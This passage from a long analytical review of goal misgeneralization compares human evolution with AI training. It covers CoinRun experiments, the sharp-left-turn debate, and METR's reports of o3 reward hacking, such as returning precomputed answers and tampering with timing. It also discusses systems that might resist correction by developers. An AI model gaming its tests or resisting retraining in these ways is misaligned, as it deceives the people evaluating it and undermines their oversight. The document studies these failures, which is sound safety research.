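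The offer also tests only whether fitness is a person's sole or overriding goal. Someone who refuses it may still give fitness some weight. A violinist might refuse to be killed and replaced by a machine that played better, and nobody would conclude that she did not care about music, because she also cares about other things, including being the one who plays. The offer does support Soares's more limited claim that people are not literally maximising fitness and regularly trade it for other things.

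He considers the reply that no small psychological change would greatly increase a person's fitness, because evolution would already have made it. On this view, people might be close to the best fitness-seekers available, even if they don't feel like fitness-seekers. The commenter TurnTrout doubts the premise. Evolution changes genes and cannot directly adjust something as abstract as how readily a person cheats when she knows she could get away with it. A change that looks small in a description of character might require an improbable combination of genetic changes. For example, a modest new interest in donating sperm would greatly raise many men's fitness, but evolution has had no time to produce it.

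Some people might accept the offer, but that would not prove that they had already wanted fitness. Another commenter, Alex Flint, observes that people easily come to believe they are maximising a single thing. Young adults who wrongly think they ultimately value money may arrange their lives around it until the belief is closer to true. A man who has read a lot of evolutionary biology might likewise decide he is a fitness maximiser and answer accordingly. His behaviour when a clinic asked for donors would be better evidence of what he wants than his answer.

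### Children without their parents' DNA

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens her healthy life, without bad side effects or changes to her personality. They expect many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and nearly everyone would be once it was cheap and reliable.

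This example separates genes from children more clearly than any of the real cases. A woman who uses contraception gives up both a child and the gene copies that child would have carried, and a man who ignores a sperm bank gives up gene copies in children he would never have met. A mother of two who accepts the treatment keeps both children, but the number of genome-equivalents she has passed on through them falls from one to zero. If she does not mind that loss, she cared about the children rather than the gene copies.

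TurnTrout's objection is that fitness may not be well enough defined for the example to work. In the ancestral environment, everything people inherited biologically was written in nucleic acids, so selection never distinguished between spreading DNA and spreading the same information in another form. The frog example has the same ambiguity, with flies in place of genomes. If the new machinery stored the parents' hereditary information in a different chemical, one could argue that their fitness was intact. The objection no longer applies if the machinery is identical in every recipient and contains nothing from either parent, because a mother who accepts that treatment gives up her hereditary information as well as her DNA.

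Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what parents would do, and nobody has carried out the experiment. IVF patients go to great trouble to have children who are genetically theirs, so some parents might well hesitate. Freedom from all disease is such a large inducement that parents who accepted might still care about their genes, but care more about protecting a child from cancer.

A better test would offer only a small inducement. Suppose the treatment did nothing except relieve mild hay fever. A parent who still accepted it would value her genes, as distinct from her children, less than that relief. If she refused, we would need to find out why. She might want her grandchildren to look like her family, in which case a version of the treatment that preserved family resemblance should satisfy her. She would be showing a concern for fitness only if she refused that version too, and did so because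 the copies of her genes would be lost.

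## Failures of competence and failures of goal in trained AI systems

Researchers cannot offer parents a treatment that replaces their DNA, but they can run comparable tests on AI systems. They choose the training reward, and after training they can change one feature of a system's environment and observe what it does. These tests distinguish two ways a trained system can fail in new conditions. In a capability failure, the system loses its competence, whatever goal it is pursuing. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues something other than its training objective.

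### How training selects a network

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a picture of a game, into an output, such as a move. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a program rewards the results, and the training algorithm changes the weights slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In supervised learning, the algorithm changes the weights to bring the network's answers closer to target answers. Neither method writes a goal into the network. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point out that two sets of weights can do equally well in training but produce different behavior elsewhere. The set that training produces depends partly on what the network learns most easily and partly on chance.

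The difference appears under distribution shift, when the network receives inputs that were rare or absent in training. Shah and colleagues mention a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Such a program may do well where doctors mainly measure suspicious lesions, but badly in a clinic where they measure all lesions or none.

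*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it. For example, a system trained on an engineer's labels may learn to predict either the correct label or what the engineer would say. No training example can distinguish these goals if the engineer never makes a mistake.

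### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, which other writers had already distinguished from capability failure in theory. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and a level lasts at most 1,000 time steps. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

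Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied widely, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

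An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit it more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them a little. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

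In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report another repetition of the experiment. On 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place, their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13%, while a crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The agent may have died or got stuck in some of the 41% of levels where it didn't collect the coin, so that figure is not a rate of goal misgeneralization. The results are also not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agents differently.

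A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variety helped further. Suppose an agent that always runs right finishes every level and hits 59% of the coins that are not at the end. With a reward of 10 per coin, it averages

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.9 = 9.92,

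while an agent that heads for the coin averages 10. A difference of less than 1% in reward was apparently enough to change what the agents learned. Shah and colleagues obtained a similar result by spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level, after which their agent could find coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. When the researchers placed the cheese anywhere in a small region near the corner during training, the agents still tended to go to the corner. This tendency weakened only once the region was quite large.

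### What the agent was running towards

As with the frog that snaps at pellets, several descriptions fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour. It might be seeking the right-hand end of the level or the wall there. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it kept moving right, through the wall.

However, the agent's two parts had learned different proxies for the coin. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. So even for a system this small, a description of "the agent's goal" has to specify which part it is about.

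A proxy can also be a step toward the reward. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

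It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it generalized by colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes.

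Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They then tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score. In this model, the probability that the agent reaches A rather than B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that chose erratically would not fit any such set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to some of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the other pairs. The predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs, while guessing would be right for 50%. Training had never rewarded these agents for choosing between two objects,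 so their consistency is good evidence that they had something like preferences in new conditions.

Agents trained on one object and then another continued to favour features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. Two agents with the same final task could therefore behave differently because of their earlier training. These were small agents in simple mazes, so the result shows that early goals can persist, but not how strongly they do so in larger systems.

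### Losing competence

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images that a CoinRun agent receives. The coin and the route to it are the same as in training, but the agent can no longer use its skills because the altered images are unlike any it learned from. In CoinRun, they count a capability failure when the character dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

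Shah and colleagues produced a failure of competence and a failure of goal in the same agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed this partner around obstacles, and kept following even though it could observe that it was losing reward at one sphere after another.

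The competent agent that followed the bad partner got a large negative score, worse than an incompetent agent that stands still or moves at random, which usually scores 0 or 1 in this game. This is why Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous than capability failure. An incompetent system can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one would never reach by accident.

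### Defining goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as follows. An agent trains to maximise a reward R and then meets new conditions. It earns little of R there because it continues to act capably but "appears to optimize a different reward" R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. Armstrong and colleagues put much the same idea in symbols. Write π for the agent's behaviour, π^R for behaviour that maximises R, E for the training environments and E′ for the new ones. Then goal misgeneralization requires an R′ for which

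π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R in E, and π ≈ π^R′ but not π^R in E′.

For CoinRun, R is a reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for getting to the right.

One objection is that "appears to optimize" is too vague, because someone can invent a reward that is maximised by almost anything an agent does. The agent that got stuck near the top of the map would perfectly optimise a reward for staying there, and every capability failure would then also be goal misgeneralization.

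Langosco and colleagues answer by comparing two explanations of the agent's route, τ. One explanation treats it as a goal-directed agent and the other as a "device" that follows fixed rules without a goal:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The first sum runs over possible rewards R. Each term is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take this route, multiplied by η(R), the weight given to R before seeing the route. The second sum does the same for possible devices d. A system shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. A reward invented to fit one odd route perfectly adds little to the first sum, because the total weight is divided among all possible rewards.

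They tested the method on routes through a grid of squares. The numbers below are negative logarithms, so a lower number means the explanation makes the route more probable.

| Route | As an agent | As a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the new goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders after starting in a new place | 72 | 69 | 7% |

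The method gave the expected answers, but Langosco and colleagues had constructed the routes to imitate each kind of behaviour rather than recording them from trained agents. They also admit that the sums soon become impossible to compute in larger environments, and that sensible weights for the possible rewards are hard to choose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define "low reward", although only the reward distinguishes the first two routes in the table.

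Shah and colleagues use a different definition, which requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions but behave in a way that fits some other goal. They count it as capable if a small amount of further training would make it do the task well. This excludes some cases that the earlier definition includes. For example, an agent that cannot see the coin may run skilfully to the right and earn little reward, but Shah and colleagues would classify this as a capability failure because the agent is incapable of heading for the coin.

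By Shah and colleagues' test, which allows a small amount of further training, the ordinary CoinRun agent probably has the required capability. Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent a reward function for reaching the coin, which their proprietary method had inferred and a human had chosen from two candidates. After 100,000 further time steps, compared with the 200 million they had used to train the standard agent, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. That is far from perfect, and how much further training counts as "small" is a matter of judgement. Shah and colleagues also call their definition of capability provisional.

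These definitions concern the goal that best describes a system's behaviour, and don't require the system to represent that goal or want anything. In the original CoinRun levels, running right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so only the designers' intention makes running right the wrong goal. The word "misgeneralization" can obscure this by suggesting that there is only one correct way to generalize from the training examples.

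### Language models that cheat on tests

Shah and colleagues had already found a harmless example in a language model, a network that learns to predict text. They showed it ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. It could do the arithmetic, but behaved as though it had to ask at least one question. More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to get through a door, but was also influenced by a useless goal-like object.

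Cheating on tests may also mean that the reward itself was wrong, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. In one experiment it describes, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from misgeneralization, in which a system scores badly on the reward it trained with. When the reward is misspecified, the system scores well even though it behaves badly.

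METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports many cases of cheating by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had given it tasks in software development and AI research. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR calls this kind of exploit "reward hacking". It found it in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and said that the rate was more than 43 times as high on another, which implies at least 30%. The model could see the whole scoring function on the second set, and METR suggests that those tasks may also have been harder.

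o3 could often tell that it was cheating. After it planned the fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. But on some other tasks it reliably said that it had done what the user wanted. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference in the task where METR tried this. When METR presented the same task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR thinks the model may have recognised the situation as artificial. A smaller comparison of five models, *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms*, also found that o3 cheated most, often despite instructions.

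METR's questions can rule out one kind of capability failure, in which the model does not understand what the user wants. Answers given afterwards are weak evidence of what happened during the task, but a review of some of o3's written reasoning, which OpenAI shared with METR, also found it reasoning about how to cheat. The definition used by Shah and colleagues also requires that the model could have solved the task honestly, which the questions don't show. A model may cheat competently because it lacks the ability to solve the task, like a student who copies because she cannot do the exam.

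METR's design also cannot distinguish goal misgeneralization from misspecification, because METR did not control the model's training. If o3's training rewarded programs for passing tests by any means, including cheating, the cheating would result from misspecification. If the training reliably penalised cheating and o3 still cheated in METR's tasks, that would be goal misgeneralization. METR thinks misspecification is more likely, because its tasks probably resemble the environments in which models are trained to get high scores.

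In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied whether learning to reward-hack leads to broader misbehaviour. Answering this question requires comparing models that have learned to cheat with otherwise similar models that have not. If only the first group misbehaves on tasks where cheating earns nothing, the training has had effects that were not needed to earn its reward. METR's tests of finished models cannot establish this. Such a result could be evidence of misgeneralization even if a badly specified reward caused the original cheating. To identify a particular goal, the researchers would also need to show that the different kinds of misbehaviour serve the same end, because a model might instead have become generally more willing to break rules.

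### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a system fails, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which is more common by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is 10. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

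Researchers put the same questions to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be partly because models reason longer about hard questions. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, although they were about as accurate.

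The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, the larger ones erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell faster with size. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

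They suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But bias and variance do not correspond neatly to failures of goal and failures of competence. If the agent with the upside-down picture gets stuck in the same place every time, its error is all bias, even though the failure is one of competence. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may simply have learned a false fact.

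Goal-directed behaviour can also show up as variance. Score each run 1 if the model cheats and 0 if it does not, with 0 as the target, and suppose it cheats in a share p of runs. Its average squared error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

If a model cheats in 14 of 20 runs, its error-incoherence is 0.3. If it cheats in 0.7% of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.993, even if every instance of cheating is a skilful attempt to raise its score. The measure can show whether failures are repeatable, but finding out whether they serve a goal requires looking at the individual runs.

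The tasks also limit what the study can show about badly chosen rewards. Measuring bias requires a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for these tasks were close to what people intended. They expect a different result when the objective is further from what people intended. As models become more capable, variance and failures to learn the training objective should shrink, but the gap between that objective and what people wanted would remain. A model rewarded for passing a test by any means might therefore cheat more consistently as it becomes more capable.

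## What the human cases can show about trained AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing from human evolution that AI systems may not want what their developers train them for years before the experiment in which a trained agent ran past a coin. Experiments on trained systems are more direct evidence, but none of them involves a system that has transformed its own surroundings, as humans have. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the pessimist defends the comparison with evolution by saying that humans are the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence.

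### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares each published a short version of the argument in 2022, three years before their book. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes both. In numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds over many thousands of generations by favouring whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. The resulting minds do not have fitness as a goal. People want food, sex, company, status and children, which went along with fitness in the ancestral environment.
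3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant way. Both processes repeatedly change a mind according to its results, and neither writes the measure of those results into the mind as a goal.
4. So training a system for an objective need not produce a system that seeks that objective.
5. As the system becomes more capable, its behaviour will depart further from the objective.
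6. A system that is capable enough will get what it seeks, with disastrous results for people.

Steps 1 to 3 support step 4, but someone can accept step 4 and reject the last two steps. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents the analogy as a reply to the natural thought that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will end up with friendly AIs.

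People's reluctance to donate sperm is good evidence for step 2. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

Yudkowsky supports step 5 by comparing beliefs with goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, so training tends to correct it. But if a goal produces well-rewarded behaviour in every training situation, training has nothing to correct, even if the goal would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. Humans could therefore learn to land on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers, while nothing pushed their goals closer to fitness. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the corresponding event in AI, in which a system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and its apparently good goals no longer lead to good behaviour in the new conditions.

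### If the human cases are mismatches

If people leave few descendants because their environment changed, developers should worry most about changes in a system's environment. They can train the system in varied environments, which helped in CoinRun, test it in unfamiliar ones, and monitor it after release.

This remedy works only if developers can anticipate the conditions that matter. Suppose a system misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the situations it will meet, and developers test it in 300 of them, chosen at random. The chance that they see no misbehaviour is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With 3,000 tests, it falls to about 5%. But if the dangerous situation does not exist yet, no number of tests drawn from present situations will include it.

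People created many of the new conditions that lowered human fitness. Our ancestors could not have practised resisting contraceptives before anyone invented them. Byrnes calls this a "self-generated distribution shift" and expects it from AI systems that can produce new ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on them without human help. In January 2025 he thought no publicly available model could do this to any significant degree.

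Natural selection takes generations to respond to a new environment, but developers who notice a problem can often retrain a system much sooner. Retraining is enough only if they notice the problem before it does serious harm and the system does not prevent them from correcting it.

### If people's goals diverge from fitness

The divergent-goal explanation suggests that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a good goal. A man who wants only sex and company may have as many children as a man who wants descendants, until he can get contraceptives. An AI system could likewise behave well in training because it has no better way to get what it wants.

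In the following invented example, developers want a system to benefit its users, but it has learned to seek high ratings from them.

| What the system can do | Rating | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Give a vague answer | 2 | 2 |
| Give a careful, correct answer | 6 | 6 |
| Give a flattering answer | 8 | 3 |
| Alter the record of ratings | 10 | 0 |

While it can carry out only the first two options, it gives careful answers. Once it learns to flatter convincingly, the benefit to the user falls from 6 to 3, and once it can alter the record, the benefit falls to 0. Its goal stays the same throughout. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues more generally that powerful optimization will eventually sacrifice anything a system does not explicitly value.

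But greater ability widens the gap only if it gives the system ways to get what it seeks without achieving the objective. Some human inventions, such as clean water, gave people what they wanted and also raised their fitness. Similarly, if the system learned to check its answers for mistakes, its ratings and the benefit to users might both rise. Byrnes nonetheless thinks the human trend is towards products that satisfy our drives more directly than earlier ones did, such as ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl. He also points out that many people do not want the most direct satisfaction available, and gives his own lack of desire to take cocaine as an example.

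A system with a divergent goal might also resist correction. Soares observes that people will fight anyone who tries to take away their enjoyment of good food and tells them to calculate their fitness instead. This is evidence about how people respond to other people, not to natural selection. Selection has no way to detect or prevent a vasectomy, so nobody has ever had to resist correction by it. The human cases show only that people who learn what selection favoured feel no duty to pursue it.

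To resist its developers, a system would need goals that last beyond a single task, an understanding that retraining would change those goals, and some means of preventing it. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares objects that they never establish that a capable AI must come to want anything. The review does mention an Anthropic experiment that might be early evidence of wants. Models grading transcripts gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models apparently cared more about preventing punishment than about grading accurately, or at least behaved as if they did. However, they may have picked up this leniency from human writing, and a preference about a stranger's punishment doesn't show that a model wants to keep its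 own goals.

Contraception and small families involve both mismatch and divergent goals, so developers who take these cases as a guide should worry about both. Varied training could reduce the number of situations in which a system's goal leads to behavior its developers don't want, but it might leave the goal unchanged. Reluctance to donate sperm suggests a less dramatic problem, a missed opportunity. For example, a system might answer every question correctly but fail to volunteer a warning its developers would have wanted.

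### Whether modern people are newly trained

Pope (2023) disputes step 3 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Selection changes genomes, and a genome builds a brain that then learns for a lifetime. A modern adult learned everything she knows in the modern environment, so Pope counts ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs. In CoinRun, by contrast, the same agent was trained and then tested. For Pope, the CoinRun equivalent of a modern human would be a second agent trained from the start on different levels, and nobody would be surprised if it behaved differently.

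Some of the human cases fit this description, such as a woman who learned in modern surroundings to want two children because the people she admires have two. But many of the women who first bought the contraceptive pill, and the Efe who took up tobacco, met something new as adults. Pope could answer that adults keep learning, so even they were not simply using what they had learned before.

Pope's objection also leaves out innate preferences, such as a baby's liking for sweetness. In his comparison, these correspond to the reward in AI training, and that reward still favours sugar even though sugar is no longer a good guide to nourishment. So if Pope is right, human history may contain fewer examples of goal misgeneralization but more of badly specified rewards, which can also occur in AI training.

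Pope also attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. Without culture, everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. In that time, natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as natural selection does. The figure is very rough, since one update to a brain may not be worth as much as one change to a gene pool, but Pope's argument depends only on the difference being huge. He sees no similar untapped source of rapid improvement for AI, because developers already put most of their computing power into training the model itself.

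Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replies that Pope's conclusion is too strong. He argues that if people had turned out to pursue fitness deliberately, and civilization had taken millions of years to develop, everyone would have taken that as a reason to worry less about AI, so the actual outcome must be some reason to worry more.

The reply is sound, but it leaves open how much more we should worry. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that training usually produces goals other than the trained objective. She thinks there is a 90% chance that humans would not seek fitness if this is true, and still a 70% chance if it is false, since selection can shape a mind only through its genes. Learning that humans don't seek fitness should raise her estimate to about 56%, whereas learning that they do would have lowered it to 25%. On these invented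 numbers, the human case is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but weak enough that Pope is nearly right to ignore it.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Pope's account should reassure anyone. If people's goals depend so heavily on what they learn and where they learn it, then the goals of AI systems may depend just as heavily on the details of their training, which developers keep changing. Pope answers that Mowshowitz has misunderstood him. He says he was rejecting both the use of humanity's sudden progress to predict the same in AI and attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

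### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and uses a story as the model instead. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, leaves, and returns in 2025. Ev stands for the programmers, the innate drives for the reward they choose, a person's lifetime of learning for training, and an adult for the trained system.

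Ev finds people raising puppies, caring intensely about the position of Jupiter and exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen without leaving the house. Some dislike the appetite or attention span she gave them and take drugs to change it. These people all learned in the environment where Ev finds them, so the story avoids Pope's objection. It suggests that even programmers who write the reward themselves may not foresee what a system will come to care about once it can invent things they never considered.

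However, Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test AI systems before release, examine their internal workings and supervise them afterwards. Byrnes acknowledges these differences and regards supervision as the most important, but he worries that people will supervise less once systems can do long and complex work on their own. Ev's surprise is also little evidence of whether she should be upset. Byrnes says she could have wanted fitness for many reasons, and whether modern humans would delight or appall her depends on those reasons.

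### How precisely training can shape a goal

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related objection to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A genome contains far less information than a brain, and none of what the animal learns during its life, so selection has only crude control over motives. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think training is more like human learning than like evolution, and they consider human learning fairly predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree.

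Precise control over a model's weights does not guarantee precise control over its goal. Gradient descent could adjust every weight of the CoinRun agents, but they learned to run to the right because that earned full reward in training. Similarly, a child who hears everyone condemn lending at interest may learn that it is wrong, or only that it makes people angry, and she will behave the same way in either case until she has a chance to lend secretly. Children also do not reliably reproduce their parents' way of life. Whole generations who grew up with many siblings had two children themselves, though few of their parents had tried to teach them anything about family size.

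According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, training a model for a task is more like animal breeding than natural selection. A breeder who wants calm dogs can watch how each dog behaves with children, and change which dogs to breed if the puppies bite. Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's online material, where they compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer. They expect any method of growing a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, to run into complications.

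Breeding is the better comparison for present systems, because their developers have particular behaviour in mind and check whether they are getting it. The comparison is less reassuring for systems that can recognise a test, since dogs do not understand what breeders are selecting for. It is also less reassuring for systems that can do things their developers cannot evaluate.

Some participants in the debate would rather avoid analogies. One contributor to the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks* thinks human learning is a better comparison than evolution, but that experiments on language models are more relevant than either. Experiments are the better evidence for step 4, because CoinRun shows that a trained system can skilfully pursue the wrong goal without assuming anything about genes. Evolution remains relevant mainly to the later steps, which concern systems that nobody can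 study yet.

### Whether selection had a constant target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala objects to step 1. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 of them. Of these, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for light colour, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough to him, which are all 36 from the first group, 36 from the second and 8 from the third. Each passes on 100 copies of the gene. The 120 copies of the light variant become 5,400, or 45 for each original copy, and the 80 copies of the dark variant become 2,600, or 32.5 each. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. But he was selecting for colour, so it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

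In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Some bacteria produce a toxin that kills their competitors, together with an antidote. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, and a new toxin-producer can invade. Sotala concludes that selection never had a single target that human minds could have missed. It favoured particular desires, such as the desire to look after children, and people still have them. A developer who rewards the same thing throughout training might therefore get a system whose goals are more robust than ours.

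A commenter on Sotala's essay replies that selection does not choose traits at random. Moths became darker in sooty areas because dark moths were more likely to survive and reproduce there. Selection came to favour a different colour, but for the same reason as before. The commenter compares this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing it. Training favours a trick that beats weak opponents only until they learn to counter it, although the aim is always to win. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's reward directly shaped it towards winning, whereas selection gave people many separate motives, only some of which concern children.

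Sotala's description of human motives is accurate, but it supports step 4 as much as it undermines step 1, because AI training could also produce a mixture of drives, none of them aimed at the objective. Training also seldom rewards just one thing. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers may then reward it for pleasing human raters and passing automatic tests. Brown and Young's agents continued to favour features of the first goal they had learned, which suggests that the earlier stages of such a sequence could have lasting effects.

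Sotala and the commenter also disagreed about how strange modern behaviour is. The commenter pointed out that a drive such as curiosity or fear of death does not specify any particular action. For most of history these drives could not have led anyone to eradicate a disease, but then, within a few generations, they helped people eradicate smallpox. Sotala replied that ancient people would have understood that project and might have celebrated the doctors. He thinks if an AI generalized its drives in a similar way, we would probably be happy with the result.

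But ancient people had the same drives as we do, so their approval of modern behavior shows only that human drives have been stable. In the argument from evolution, developers correspond to natural selection, and they care whether a system's drives still serve the training objective. If we judged a CoinRun agent by the drive of an earlier version that also ran to the right, running right would count as success even when the agent missed the coin it was trained to reach.

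### Whether humanity is a success

Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* but draws the opposite conclusion. He measures success by something like the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. Many individuals fail to reproduce, but on this measure that doesn't matter if the population thrives. He would count as failure a species that became too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out, and there is no known example of one, such as a dinosaur civilization that left ruins. He adds that if too many people stopped having children, genes that made others deliberately seek descendants would spread.

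He concedes that we could not be here to discuss it if our own species had failed in this way. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence, since it may mean only that no earlier species on Earth became intelligent enough to build cities.

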